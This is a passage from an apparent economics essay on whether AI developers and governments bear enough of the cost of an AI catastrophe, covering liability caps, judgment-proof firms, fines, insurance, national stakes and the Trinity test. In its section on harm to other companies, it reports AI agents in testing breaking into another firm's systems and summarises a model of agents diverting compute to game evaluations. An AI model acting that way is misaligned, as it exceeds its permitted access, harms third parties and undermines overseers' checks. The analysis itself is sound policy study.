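These percentages are only indirect estimates of b. They use revenue, which is larger than profit, and Stanford's AI institute, HAI, reports record computing costs alongside the fast growth in revenue. The comparison also leaves out business customers, who may pay more. The survey answers are hypothetical. Half of users would have given up the tools for about $11, so a minority accounts for most of the total. Users were also asked about losing every AI tool, but a developer deciding on a release needs to know how much better the new system is than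 what people already have.

Even so, a low b makes the objection serious. A developer with a φ of 4 per cent would be too cautious about releasing systems if it kept 2.2 per cent of their value, and too hasty if it kept 8 per cent. A small φ is therefore not enough to show that a lone developer releases too early, because φ has to be compared with b.

Even when b is low, though, the developer spends too little on safety. In the baseline example, a catastrophe costs $100 trillion and φ is 4 per cent. Suppose a safe system is worth $5 trillion to the world and the developer keeps 2.2 per cent of that. The developer then has $4.11 trillion at stake and the planner has $105 trillion, so the developer accepts about 25 times the planner's risk.

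### A developer that keeps most of the value

A lone developer could raise b by charging more. In survey figures that Collis presented, 27.5 per cent of users would have refused $150 to give up AI tools for a month. If those users would also pay $150 a month, a monopolist charging that price would collect about $41 for each current user, out of an average value of $98. Actual revenue would be lower, because people usually ask more to give something up than they would pay to get it. A developer that could charge each customer a different price, or that used its best systems in its own businesses, could keep more of the value.

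Choi and colleagues list several reasons why a leading developer might become dominant. Its users supply data that improve its models, and its own AI can help it program the next model faster. Customers who have built their work around one system find it hard to switch. Choi and colleagues also cite research suggesting that the data advantage is weaker where competitors can get the same data or where more data soon stops helping.

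Suppose the developer's profit rises from $10 billion to $90 billion, while the total benefit and the developer's liability both stay at $100 billion. In a single period with no further safety work available, the developer with the lower profit releases only if the chance of catastrophe is below 9 per cent, which is also the planner's limit. With the higher profit, it releases at any chance below 47 per cent. Its liability would have to rise to $900 billion for its limit to match the planner's again.

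The larger profit also gives the developer more to lose, $190 billion instead of $110 billion. If each $1 billion of spending divides the risk by e, the developer now leaves a risk of about 0.5 per cent instead of 0.9. When money can remove most of the danger, a developer that keeps more of the value may therefore run a safer system.

The result is much worse if spending cannot remove the danger. Suppose a 20 per cent chance of catastrophe remains however much the developer spends. If the developer stood to make a profit of $10 billion, it would not release the system. With a profit of $90 billion, it would expect to gain $52 billion by releasing the system, while the world would expect to lose $120 billion.

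## What a firm stands to lose

In the last example, the developer with the larger profit would match the planner only if it faced a liability of $900 billion. But a court can take only what a company has. If the company is worth $200 billion, its owners lose $200 billion whether the judgment is for $900 billion or $9 trillion, so the difference doesn't matter to them financially.

### Care stops rising once the harm exceeds the assets

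Lawyers call a party judgment-proof when it cannot pay for the harm it causes. In *The Judgment Proof Problem*, Shavell (1986) analysed how this affects the party's behaviour. In his example, someone with $30,000 treats a liability of $100,000 exactly like one of $30,000.

Shavell's model has the same form as the earlier calculation of safety spending. Under strict liability, the party that caused the harm pays for it whether or not it was careless. A firm with assets A that cares only about its average financial result then chooses s to minimise

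s + p(s) × min(harm, A).

The firm and the planner choose the same level of care as long as the firm can pay for the harm. Once the harm exceeds A, the most the firm can pay, the firm's loss stops growing. A worse catastrophe then gives it no reason to take more care, and if A is low enough, it takes none.

For example, a firm worth $1 trillion might face the faster of the two risk curves used earlier, which starts at 10 per cent and falls by a factor of e with each $10 billion of spending.

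| Harm from the catastrophe | Share the firm weighs (φ) | Firm's spending and remaining risk | Planner's spending and remaining risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.5 trillion | 100% | $16 billion, 2% | $16 billion, 2% |
| $10 trillion | 10% | $23 billion, 1% | $46 billion, 0.1% |
| $1,000 trillion | 0.1% | $23 billion, 1% | $92 billion, 0.001% |

A harm of $1,000 trillion equals about ten years of world economic output. The firm prepares for it exactly as it would for a harm a hundredth of that size, and leaves the world with an expected loss of $10 trillion.

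Limited assets also distort a firm's decision about whether to go ahead at all. Shavell's example is an electricity company with $100 million that builds a nuclear plant capable of doing billions of dollars of damage. The firm in the table expects a system to cost it $33 billion, which includes $23 billion of safety spending and $10 billion for a 1 per cent chance of losing $1 trillion. It will release any system worth more than $33 billion to its owners, whether the possible harm is $10 trillion or $1,000 trillion.

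A negligence rule does better, though not by enough. Under this rule the firm pays only if it took less than due care. Shavell shows that this can make a firm take proper care even when its assets are somewhat smaller than the harm. But if the court sets due care at the planner's level and the harm is $10 trillion, due care costs the firm in the table $46 billion. Falling short of it costs $33 billion on average, so the firm would rather be negligent.

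On this risk curve, a firm meets the standard only if its assets are at least 1/e (about 37 per cent) of the harm. A $1 trillion firm would therefore be as careful as the planner for harms up to about $2.7 trillion, but only up to $1 trillion under strict liability.

Shavell treats care as effort, which does not use up the injurer's money. *On the Judgment Proof Problem*, a later reply, finds that strict liability produces more care than negligence if care costs money. Under strict liability, a firm that a disaster would bankrupt pays for safety partly with money it would lose anyway in the disaster, whereas a firm that has met the negligence standard would keep its assets and so bears the full cost of its safety measures. In the example above, this effect is too small to change the ranking because the chance of disaster is only 1 per cent.

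### What OpenAI and Anthropic are worth

The firm in the table is about the size of the leading AI companies. OpenAI (2026) valued itself at $852 billion after a March funding round. In November it raised $15 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, according to a CNBC report cited in Interfax-Ukraine's *OpenAI провела інвестраунд на $15 млрд, отримавши оцінку в $1,25 трлн*.

Anthropic was worth $965 billion in June, according to Bloomberg's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026). By November, possible buyers of its shares were discussing valuations of $1.2 to $1.3 trillion, down from an earlier $1.5 trillion, according to Інше ТВ's *ШІ-гіганта OpenAI оцінили у $1,25 трлн* (2026), a Ukrainian report citing Bloomberg.

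A firm worth $1.25 trillion takes into account all of a $0.5 trillion harm, but only 12.5 per cent of a $10 trillion harm and 0.125 per cent of a $1,000 trillion harm. In the earlier example of a $100 trillion catastrophe, the developer had $4 trillion at stake, more than three times investors' valuation of either company. If it had $1.25 trillion at stake instead, φ would be 1.25 per cent, and on the faster curve the developer would leave a risk of 0.8 per cent rather than 0.25 per cent.

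At OpenAI's March valuation, the same calculation gives a remaining risk of about 1.2 per cent, so eight months of rising value would have cut the risk by a third if the company behaved as the model assumes. But a company's value usually rises because investors expect larger profits from its AI, and the prospect of those profits also gives it more reason to release a risky system.

Victims could not collect most of this value. Interfax-Ukraine reports that OpenAI had revenue of about $10 billion in the third quarter and an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion. Its valuation rests on profits that investors expect in later years. If the company caused a catastrophe, few people would still expect those profits, and a court selling off the business might raise a small fraction of $1.25 trillion. The owners would still have lost the whole amount, and their incentive to avoid the disaster depends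 on that loss rather than on the sum left to compensate victims.

*AI Safety Is Underfunded by Design* (Baker, 2026) quotes a hypothetical from the AI policy writer Dean Ball in which a criminal uses an Anthropic model for a cyberattack that does $5 trillion of damage. Ball puts Anthropic's value at $800 billion, so a lawsuit for the damage would take the company far past insolvency. He concludes that such a company has "little incentive" to avoid catastrophic harm if doing so is costly now. Ball's essay *Aviate, Navigate, Communicate*, published two weeks before Baker's post, argues more generally that markets and liability law often handle catastrophic risks badly, but it doesn't contain the $5 trillion example.

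Baker accepts the structure of the argument but objects to the word "little". He supposes that the attack has a 1 in 10,000 chance of happening, so the expected harm is $500 million. Much of a company's value is goodwill, and he assumes that a $400 billion bill would be enough to bankrupt this one. He caps its loss at that amount, which makes avoiding the attack worth $40 million to the company. Assuming diminishing returns to safety spending, he calculates that the company would spend $13.3 million, while the full harm would justify $35.2 million.

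Those budgets assume the faster risk curve, on which each $8.7 million spent divides the risk by e. The company then accepts 12.5 times the risk that a planner would. But Baker's cap is too low. If a $400 billion bill also destroys the rest of the company's value, the owners lose $800 billion. The company then spends about $19 million and accepts 6.25 times the planner's risk. Ball is right that the incentive eventually stops growing with the harm, but up to that point the owners have an incentive to protect everything they have in the company.

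The owners may also have money invested elsewhere. Investors in OpenAI's November round included the fund manager T. Rowe Price, and a fund with shares in many industries would lose on those shares too if a catastrophe damaged the whole economy. A developer that acted for such investors would consider those losses as well as the loss of its own value. It would still leave out losses on anything its investors do not own, and the people who run it may think mainly about the company's own shares.

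An article in Lawfare lists the judgment-proof problem among the main reasons AI companies invest too little in safety, along with the race between them and the slow pace of regulation. For scale, it cites an estimate that the coronavirus pandemic cost the United States $16 trillion. A firm worth $1.25 trillion would take into account about 8 per cent of a loss that size.

### Fines and insurance

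Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can also fine a company that provides general-purpose AI models up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with revenue of $10 billion a quarter, the maximum fine is about $1.2 billion, or 0.1 per cent of OpenAI's November valuation.

American state penalties are much smaller. California's frontier AI law requires large developers to assess and reduce catastrophic risks and to report critical safety incidents, as CMS's *Mythos, Project Glasswing and regulating catastrophic risk caused by AI models* explains. The maximum civil penalty is $1 million per violation. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, sets maximums of $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

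A fine imposed after a catastrophe adds nothing to a firm's losses if the catastrophe has already bankrupted it. But a firm pays a fine for skipping a required test even if no disaster follows. For a firm worth $1 trillion, avoiding a guaranteed $1 billion fine is worth as much as removing a 0.1 per cent chance of ruin. Rules enforced before any harm occurs can therefore influence a firm that could not pay for the damage from a catastrophe, if the fine is large compared with the cost of obeying.

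Present fines are often too small to make a company delay a release for more testing. The company with the two-year lead would lose $10 billion by testing for another year, and the lower risk was worth $2 billion to it. Even if it were sure to be fined $1.2 billion for skipping the test, testing would be worth only $3.2 billion to it, so it would release and pay the fine.

An order to stop selling could cost a firm far more than a fine. In *AI #179 Part 2*, Zvi Mowshowitz describes the FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress that builds on the California and New York laws and, as introduced, would create an emergency shutdown authority. Stopping all sales for three months would cost a company of OpenAI's size about $10 billion in revenue. If the company expected regulators to use this power against unsafe systems, the threat could outweigh any fine now available.

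A law can also reduce what a firm stands to lose. Suppose a statute capped the $1 trillion firm's liability at $100 billion and the firm lost nothing else in a disaster. On the faster curve, the first dollar of safety spending would then save the firm no more than a dollar, so it would spend nothing and leave the risk at 10 per cent.

A firm insured against the full harm would pay a premium that reflects it, but Shavell shows that a judgment-proof firm has little reason to buy such cover. If the person with $30,000 insures against a liability of $100,000, seven-tenths of the premium pays for losses that would otherwise fall on the victims. For a firm worth $1 trillion and a harm of $10 trillion, the share is nine-tenths. If the chance of disaster is 1 per cent, fair cover would cost the firm $100 billion, while going without would cost it $10 billion on average.

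In Shavell's model, a firm that cares only about its average result never buys insurance cover beyond the value of its assets, and a firm that dislikes risk does so only if its assets are above a critical level. If the insurer can check the firm's precautions, it charges less for better ones, and the firm takes as much care as a social planner would. Otherwise, the firm has less reason to be careful than before it was insured, because the insurer now pays for the disaster.

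An insurer can verify installed equipment more easily than behaviour. Shavell's example of something hard to verify is how well a power company trains its plant operators. Much AI safety work is probably closer to training than to equipment. An insurer can confirm that a developer ran a test, but would find it much harder to judge whether the staff took a worrying result seriously. An insurer can also run out of money, so a policy for $10 trillion is worth only what the insurer could pay.

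### When the harm falls on another company

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face had no say in how OpenAI ran its tests. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (Pinter, 2026) cites the attack as an example of AI agents imposing costs on other firms.

EU law may not even have required OpenAI to report the attack. The AI Act makes providers report serious incidents, but the only part of the definition that plausibly fits this case is serious harm to property. According to the Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky*, property here seems to mean physical objects, and the attack damaged none. However, the institute also discusses the Commission's own way around this limit for cybersecurity incidents.

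Investors did not obviously punish OpenAI either. Four months after the attack, they valued it at 47 per cent more than in March. The company had hoped for $1.4 trillion and accepted $1.25 trillion, but Інше ТВ attributes the change in investors' mood to fears about overspending on AI infrastructure and possible obstacles to building data centres. OpenAI might have been worth more without the attack, but these valuations suggest that any loss was small for a company of its size.

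That is weak support for the view that reputation makes developers careful. In principle, reputation could make a firm too careful about small accidents, since an accident that did $1 billion of damage and frightened away customers might cost the firm $50 billion in lost business. But a firm can lose its reputation only once, and the value of that reputation is already part of what investors pay for the company. Reputation therefore cannot raise the firm's loss from a $10 trillion catastrophe above the value of the company.

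Pinter's own model concerns a market of many small firms. Each firm gives computing capacity to an AI agent, which may divert some of it from useful work to an unauthorised task, such as gaming an evaluation. The more capacity the agents divert in total, the higher the chance of an event that destroys part of everyone's output.

Market prices somewhat limit how much capacity the agents divert to the unauthorised task. When the agents divert more, firms want fewer workers and wages fall, which makes each remaining unit of useful AI work more profitable. Profit is part of the agents' objective, so they divert less than they otherwise would. The risk of a common loss weakens this effect, because the loss would cut profits but not the agents' scores on the unauthorised task.

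Investors in Pinter's model know that a shared loss is possible, but each is too small to affect its probability and so ignores its own contribution. In his one-sector economy, they can therefore build more AI capacity than is good for society. A single firm that owned all production would consider how its investment affected the risk to its own profits, so it would have more reason than the small firms to limit that risk.

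But Pinter's common loss falls on workers as well as owners. If wages were 60 per cent of all income, a profit-seeking owner of the whole economy would weigh only the other 40 per cent of the loss. A lone developer would own much less than the whole economy, so its φ would be even lower. Pinter does not model a single human owner, and the nearest case is an extension in which one AI system controls the agents of many firms. This can increase or reduce diversion, because the system considers both the common loss and the lower wages that diversion brings.

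### Staff who would die, and firms with a mission

If a catastrophe killed everyone, nobody would be left to sue the firm, but its founders and staff would die too. Their wish to survive, which a profit calculation leaves out, makes the firm's stake in the worst outcomes larger than its market value.

The increase in the firm's stake depends on how much its owners and employees would pay to avoid a small risk of death. Suppose 5,000 of them would each pay $10,000 to avoid a 1 in 1,000 chance of dying. That values each life at $10 million and all 5,000 at $50 billion, which raises the stake of a $1 trillion firm by 5 per cent. A planner who used the same value for eight billion people would count a loss of $80,000 trillion. The firm would take into account about 0.001 per cent of that loss, even though everyone in it would die.

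One objection is that firms do not make decisions by adding up what their staff would pay to avoid the risk. A founder who is already very rich gains little from another billion dollars, and might refuse a 1 per cent chance of death at any price. If so, the founder's fear of dying would do more for safety than the firm's financial stake.

AI Impacts' *Incentives to create AI systems known to pose extinction risks* (2022) argues that nobody should rely on self-interest to deter developers. What a person stands to lose by taking an extinction risk can be small compared with the benefits to them, even if they care unusually strongly about humanity's future. The page also points to coordination problems, because a person who expects others to take the risk anyway sees less point in refusing. A lone developer could not give that reason, but would have the same personal losses and benefits to weigh.

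There is a little evidence from inside the industry. Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) reports that an Anthropic researcher resigned in September 2026, warning that the leading AI companies were "gambling with our lives", and that one of his colleagues put the chance of human extinction from AI above 10 per cent. The danger moves some people to leave, but a firm can evidently also employ people who put the risk that high, perhaps because they think they can lower it by staying.

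Some firms say that they care about more than their owners and staff. Lehr and Restrepo (2025), in *Price of Intelligence*, model such a firm, and theirs has a monopoly on an AI system that can do human work. The firm values its profits, the welfare of households and the stability of the labour market. It sets its price P according to

(P − MC)/P = M/ε,

where MC is the cost of producing one more unit and ε measures how strongly demand falls when the price rises. For a firm that cares only about profit, M is 1. If it also puts a weight μ on welfare, and has no concern about who gains or about disrupted jobs, M falls to 1 − μ. With an ε of 2, the profit-seeker charges twice its cost, and a firm with a μ of one half charges a third more than its cost.

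Lehr and Restrepo apply the model to AI systems that could do each of 525 American jobs at half the cost of a worker. They find that a firm that values welfare should charge less than a profit-seeker and so spread AI more widely, while a firm that worries only about profit and disrupted jobs should at first charge more. They explicitly exclude existential risk. Restrepo sits on Anthropic's economic advisory council.

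The same kind of weight on outsiders' losses can greatly reduce the risk of catastrophe because, unlike liability, it is not capped at the value of the firm's assets. Suppose the $1 trillion firm counts every dollar that outsiders lose as one cent of its own. For a harm of $10 trillion, this adds about $100 billion to its stake and hardly changes its behaviour. For a harm of $1,000 trillion, it adds about $10 trillion, and on the faster curve the remaining risk falls from 1 per cent to 0.09 per cent. That is still 90 times the planner's risk, but when the harm is very large, even a small weight reduces the risk far more than liability does.

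Whether a real firm's conscience carries even that much weight is disputed. Schneier and Sanders (2026), in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, recall that the founders of OpenAI and Anthropic feared what ordinary corporations would do with AI and presented their own laboratories as the exception. They argue that the market then led both companies to protect future investor value instead of the public interest. Their opinion essay does not measure how either company makes safety decisions.

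The companies' behaviour in 2026 is better evidence, though it is hard to interpret. OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some of their work that year despite competing with each other. With sales of $10 billion a quarter, OpenAI would lose about $1.5 billion if a pause set back all its sales by two weeks. The actual loss would probably be smaller, since existing products stay on sale while training stops. A company worth $1.25 trillion would gain from a pause costing $1.5 billion if it lowered the chance of ruin by more than about 0.12 percentage points. The pauses therefore show that the companies accept some cost for safety, but a company with no concern for outsiders could have made the same choice.

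Anthropic has also said what might persuade it to accept a longer delay. Bloomberg reports that days after filing to go public, the company suggested that the world might benefit from slower AI development if its peers around the world agreed and someone could enforce the agreement. Critics have long accused the company of exaggerating the danger of its products to advertise them. A developer with a clear lead would already have most of what Anthropic asked for, because no rival could overtake it while it waited. If fear of rivals keeps Anthropic from slowing down alone, it should slow down once it has such a lead. But it would still lose revenue for every month of delay, and it did not commit to bearing that cost in its statement.

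## What a state stands to lose

A government that runs its own AI project has far more to lose than a company, because it can count the losses of a whole population. Suppose it values each life at $10 million, as the firm did for its staff. A catastrophe that killed all 340 million Americans would then cost it $3,400 trillion, more than 3,000 times what the $1 trillion firm and its staff stood to lose.

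On the faster risk curve, an American project that weighed this loss would spend about $104 billion on safety and leave a risk of about 3 in a million, compared with about 1 in 100 for the firm. A planner who counted all 8.2 billion people would spend about $136 billion and leave a risk of about 1 in 8 million. Spending may not be able to reduce the risk that far. If it could, moving the project from a firm to a state would remove nearly all the risk, but the remainder would still be 24 times the risk under the planner.

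### Shares by population and by output

A country's share of the world's loss depends on how the loss is measured. The table uses round figures for 2025, with output at market exchange rates. The last two columns show the risk each state would accept on the faster curve, as a multiple of the risk the planner would accept.

| Country | Share of world population | Share of world output | Risk multiple, by population | Risk multiple, by output |
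|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 4% | 26% | 24 | 4 |
| China | 17% | 17% | 6 | 6 |
| Singapore | 0.07% | 0.5% | 1,300 | 200 |

If a catastrophe kills everyone and all lives are valued equally, a country's share of the loss is its share of the world's population. If lives are instead valued in proportion to their country's income per head, its share of the loss is its share of world output, because population times income per head is total income. Under the second rule, one American life counts for about as much as six average lives, or thirty Indian ones.

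Income affects φ because governments usually base the value of a life on what people will pay to avoid small risks of death, and richer people will pay more. But poor people offer less mainly because they have less money, so this does not show that death is a smaller loss to them. A planner who counts everyone equally would base φ on population when the harm is deaths. Output is a better basis when a catastrophe mostly destroys production, and the American φ would then be close to a quarter.

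The United States stands to lose $3,400 trillion under both rules, so switching from one to the other does not make it any more careful. φ rises from 4 to 26 per cent only because the planner's total for the world falls from $82,000 trillion to about $13,000 trillion.

China's two shares are about the same because its income per head is close to the world average. The population figure, though, assumes that the Chinese government would pay as much to save a life as the planner would. If it valued its citizens' lives in proportion to their income, at about $1.5 million each, while the planner valued every life at $10 million, China's φ would be below 3 per cent.

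### What a ton of carbon costs Americans, and everyone

Climate policy is a rare case in which one government has estimated the damage from a harm both to its own country and to the whole world. The social cost of carbon is the estimated damage, in dollars, from emitting one more ton of carbon dioxide. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Social Cost of Greenhouse Gases* (2025), American agencies have used such estimates since 2008 to work out what their rules are worth. A ton emitted in Ohio also does damage in Bangladesh, so the agencies must decide whether to count that damage.

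The Obama administration counted the worldwide damage from emissions. The Heritage Foundation (2025) reports that its estimates for emissions in 2050 ranged from $26 to $95 a metric ton. The administration's central figure for emissions in 2020 was about $50 in 2018 prices. The first Trump administration disbanded the working group behind these numbers and counted only damage within the United States, which gave figures of roughly $1 to $7 a ton. The Biden administration returned to counting global damage, using a figure of $51 at first and $190 later.

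Much of this movement came from changes unrelated to whether damage abroad was counted. The $1 figure used a discount rate of 7 per cent a year, while the $190 figure used 2 per cent and new damage models. At a common rate of 3 per cent, the domestic figure was about $7 and the earlier global one about $50. That makes the American φ for carbon about 14 per cent, which is between the US shares of world population and output. The true figure may be higher, because damage abroad can affect Americans through trade and migration, and the models capture little of this.

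In January 2025, President Trump signed an executive order that disbanded the working group again. Jeffrey Clark, then acting head of the White House office that reviews regulations, told agencies how to apply it in *Guidance Implementing Section 6 of Executive Order 14154* (Clark, 2025). They were to consider greenhouse gases only where a statute plainly requires it, and then to consider only domestic effects unless the law demands more. He justified leaving out foreigners by quoting the aim to "prioritize the interests of the American people". Chemnick (2025) reported in *White House bars agencies from using social cost of carbon* that the guidance revoked the $190 figure.

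Clark also told agencies not to put a dollar value on the damage from emissions, even where courts make them measure the emissions. He argued that the uncertainties are too great, including those about future economic growth, population, technology, discount rates and whether human emissions are changing the climate. Damage without a dollar value is easily treated as zero in a comparison of dollar costs and benefits, so this approach can leave out Americans' losses as well as foreigners'. In February 2026 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) also repealed its 2009 finding that greenhouse gases endanger public health, which had been the basis for its limits on vehicle emissions.

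A state's φ can therefore fall well below its share of the harm. The chance and cost of an AI catastrophe are even harder to estimate than climate damage, so an official who applied Clark's reasoning to AI would leave the catastrophe out of the calculation.

Another objection in the executive order, as quoted by the EPA, is that the estimates make American industry uncompetitive, so production moves to less efficient foreign producers and the environment suffers more. Restraint could then fail even if the government did care about foreigners, but only because rivals would take over the work, and a lone AI developer has no such rivals.

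However, Shulman and Thornley say in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* that saving foreigners' lives is morally important. They add that counting foreigners changed the balance of costs and benefits in decisions on power plants and fuel efficiency.

A government can also take foreigners' losses into account out of self-interest, in the hope that other governments will do the same for its citizens. The United States needs that reciprocity on climate. The economist Scott Barrett notes in *Why We Need to Focus on Global Public Goods*, published in Resources after the 2007 climate conference in Bali, that even the two largest emitters, China and the United States, were each responsible for no more than a quarter of the problem. But a state that leads AI development by a wide margin has less to gain from reciprocity because it does not need other states to hold back, so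 the case for counting foreigners' losses rests more on morality.

### What a state should spend on its own citizens' behalf

The main reply is that even a government that gave no weight to foreigners would have good reason to do much more to prevent a catastrophe than governments do now. Shulman and Thornley argue this using the cost-benefit methods that American agencies already apply to road safety and pollution.

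In "How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?", Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people. From the philosopher Toby Ord's estimates for AI, engineered pandemics and nuclear war, they derive a risk of about 17 per cent over a century, or 1.85 per cent over a decade. On those figures, an average American would have about a 1 per cent chance of dying in such a catastrophe within ten years, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

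In "How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?", Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley propose measures that would cost less than $400 billion over a decade and, in their view, lower the risk of a global catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points. Since such a catastrophe would kill at least five-ninths of the world's people, each American's risk of death would fall by about 0.055 percentage points. Across 330 million Americans, that would save 181,500 lives on average. At $7 million a life, the low end of the Department of Transportation's range, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.

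Shulman and Thornley then assume that the government pays the whole cost at once and gets the benefit only after ten years. Discounted at 7 per cent a year, the benefit is worth $646 billion. About $517 billion of it goes to Americans who are already alive, so the measures pass the test even if the government ignores foreigners and future generations.

These numbers are deliberately cautious. Shulman and Thornley think a reduction of 0.5 percentage points is more likely. With that figure, the department's main value of $11.8 million per life and a 3 per cent discount rate, the benefit is about $8 trillion, more than 20 times the cost.

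The size of the risk reduction is the weakest part of the argument. Shulman and Thornley support it by asking readers to imagine a thousand versions of the present world and judge whether the measures would prevent a catastrophe in at least one. If the reduction were half their minimum, the cautious estimate of the benefit would be $323 billion and the package would fail the cost-benefit test. It would also fail if a year of healthy life were valued at $50,000, a threshold researchers often use for medical treatments, because the benefit would then be about $206 billion. Shulman and Thornley reject that threshold as arbitrary and outdated, and think many of the individual measures would pass it anyway.

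The case for the AI measures is stronger than for the whole package, because most of the money goes to preventing pandemics. AI safety and governance would receive at most $10 billion over the decade. On the cautious assumptions, that spending pays for itself if it lowers the risk of a global catastrophe by about 0.0016 percentage points, or 1 in 65,000. Shulman and Thornley put actual spending on reducing catastrophic AI risk below $100 million a year, citing a 2020 estimate.

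If they are even roughly right, governments spend far less on prevention than their own citizens' interests justify. One proposed reason is that politicians and regulators gain little by pressing for prevention. In practice, a state's φ may therefore be much lower than its share of the world's population.

But a government that followed Shulman and Thornley's advice would still spend less than a planner would. On their cautious assumptions, the United States should pay up to $646 billion to lower the risk by 0.1 percentage points. A planner who valued all 5 billion lives at $7 million each would pay up to about $17.8 trillion for the same reduction, or about $2.5 trillion if the planner valued lives by income. Shulman and Thornley give the example of a $1 trillion measure that would be too expensive for the United States alone but worth funding for a coalition of nations.

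The faster the returns on safety spending diminish, the less this remaining gap matters. Shulman and Thornley expect them to diminish steeply, partly because precautions overlap. If safer laboratories halve the chance of an outbreak and early detection halves the chance that an outbreak becomes a catastrophe, whichever is adopted second removes only half as much risk as it would have removed alone. They use this to argue that a policy based on cost-benefit analysis would achieve nearly as much as one that gave overwhelming weight to future generations. The same reasoning applies to a policy that also gave weight to foreigners.

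In the earlier example of a $100 trillion catastrophe, a state with a φ of 4 per cent would achieve about 98 per cent of the planner's risk reduction on the faster curve and about 87 per cent on the slower one. So getting governments to act in their own citizens' interests might improve safety more than getting them to consider foreigners' interests too.

That conclusion applies to safety that a government can buy. The decision to release a dangerous system is different, because the state may keep much of the benefit while most of the harm falls abroad. Suppose a system is worth $50 trillion to the world if it works and does $1,000 trillion of harm if it fails. A state that receives half the benefit and bears 4 per cent of the harm gains on average from releasing it if the risk of failure is below 38 per cent. For the planner, who counts all the benefit and harm, the limit is about 5 per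 cent. A state that bears 26 per cent of the harm has a limit of about 9 per cent, which is still higher than the planner's.

### When one country's stake is enough

In his Resources article, Barrett imagines that a massive asteroid will hit the Earth in 25 years and almost certainly cause human extinction. Engineers know several ways to deflect it, and one successful effort would protect everyone. Barrett argues that a single country would have reason to pay for the whole mission, so countries would not need to cooperate. He contrasts this with smallpox, which the world could eradicate only if every country took part, and with climate change, which depends on all countries' total emissions.

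Safety work by a lone AI developer resembles asteroid defence in that one actor's effort protects everyone. In Barrett's asteroid example, the United States has enough at stake to pay for a defence mission alone, because its near-certain loss of $3,400 trillion exceeds the cost of any plausible mission. A planner acting for the whole world would have 24 times as much at stake, but would also choose to pay for the mission.

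The United States and the planner would disagree if the collision were unlikely. If the asteroid had a one in a million chance of hitting, deflecting it would be worth $3.4 billion to the United States acting only for itself and $82 billion to the planner, so only the planner would fund a $20 billion mission. A state that holds back an AI system also gives up whatever the system would have earned or won for it, whereas deflecting an asteroid sacrifices no benefit. The state's own stake may therefore be too small to make it stop even when the danger is much greater than one in a million.

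### The Trinity test

On 16 July 1945 the United States exploded the first atomic bomb in the New Mexico desert, in a test called Trinity. The project had begun as a race with Germany. But in November 1944 an American mission following the troops into Europe concluded that Germany had no bomb and would not have one soon. By the time of the test, Germany had surrendered. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the project once it was clear Germany had no bomb, but nearly everyone else stayed.

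Some of the scientists had considered whether the explosion might destroy the world. Horgan's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth* contains a 1991 interview with Hans Bethe, who led the project's theoretical division. Bethe recalled that in 1942 Edward Teller asked whether the heat of a bomb could make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse, releasing enough energy to keep the reaction going. Robert Oppenheimer, soon to direct the Los Alamos laboratory, took the question to his superior, Arthur Compton. Bethe calculated that such a reaction was incredibly unlikely.

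Teller, Emil Konopinski and Cloyd Marvin examined the problem in more detail in a 1946 report, quoted in Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*. They concluded that a self-sustaining reaction was unlikely at any temperature, because the heated air would always lose energy faster than fusion could supply it. But they called for further work because their argument was complex and lacked a satisfactory experimental basis.

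The evidence for the famous number attached to this episode is poor. In 1959 the novelist Pearl Buck published what she presented as an interview with Compton. In her article, according to Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World*, Compton decided to go ahead only if the chance of disaster was below three in a million. Horgan instead reports that Compton approved the test after calculating odds slightly below one in three million, about a ninth of Buck's figure. A historian quoted in the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *Enormous Uncertainties* gives 3 in 10 million.

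Nautilus questions how much of the interview took place, because many of Compton's quotations match his 1956 memoir almost word for word. In the passages from CounterPunch's *Trinity Bomb Test* (2025), Compton demands a "firm and reliable conclusion" that the bomb could not explode the air or the sea, and gives no numerical limit. Bethe said that Buck had completely misunderstood Compton and that ignition was impossible, so there was no probability to calculate.

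Even if the figure of three in a million were genuine, we could not tell from it whose lives the decision-makers counted. In a world of about 2.3 billion people, that risk amounts to about 7,000 expected deaths, some 420 of them American. A government that counted only its own citizens could easily have accepted it, since the battle of Okinawa had just killed more than 12,000 Americans. A planner who counted everyone might have accepted it too if the bomb seemed likely to shorten the war, which was still killing many thousands of people a week.

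The United States was a lone developer in July 1945, but it was under pressure. It was still fighting Japan, and President Truman was about to meet Stalin and other Allied leaders at Potsdam. *Over the Desert, A Nuclear Dawn*, in The Christian Science Monitor, recounts that Japan rejected the Allies' demand for surrender and that American bombs struck Hiroshima on 6 August and Nagasaki three days later. The decision to test the bomb is therefore not evidence of what a state would do without a rival or a war.

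Compton reportedly said that it would be better to accept slavery under the Nazis than to risk "drawing the final curtain on mankind", which suggests that he did consider people outside the United States. But the people who assessed the danger all worked on the bomb, and the project was secret, so most of the people who might have died could not know about the risk, let alone object. Bethe (1946) explained the question publicly in March, eight months after the test.

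The project's treatment of its neighbours is better documented. According to the National Security Archive, plans at one stage called for no protective measures unless people suffered serious injuries. Oppenheimer did not approve a recommendation on when to evacuate residents until six days before the test. Most of those residents were American citizens, and a state is supposed to count its own citizens' losses in full.

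## The losses of people not yet born

A project run by a world government would count every living person's losses, so its φ would be 1 on the measure used so far. But the government would answer only to living people, so φ would fall below 1 if L included the losses of later generations.

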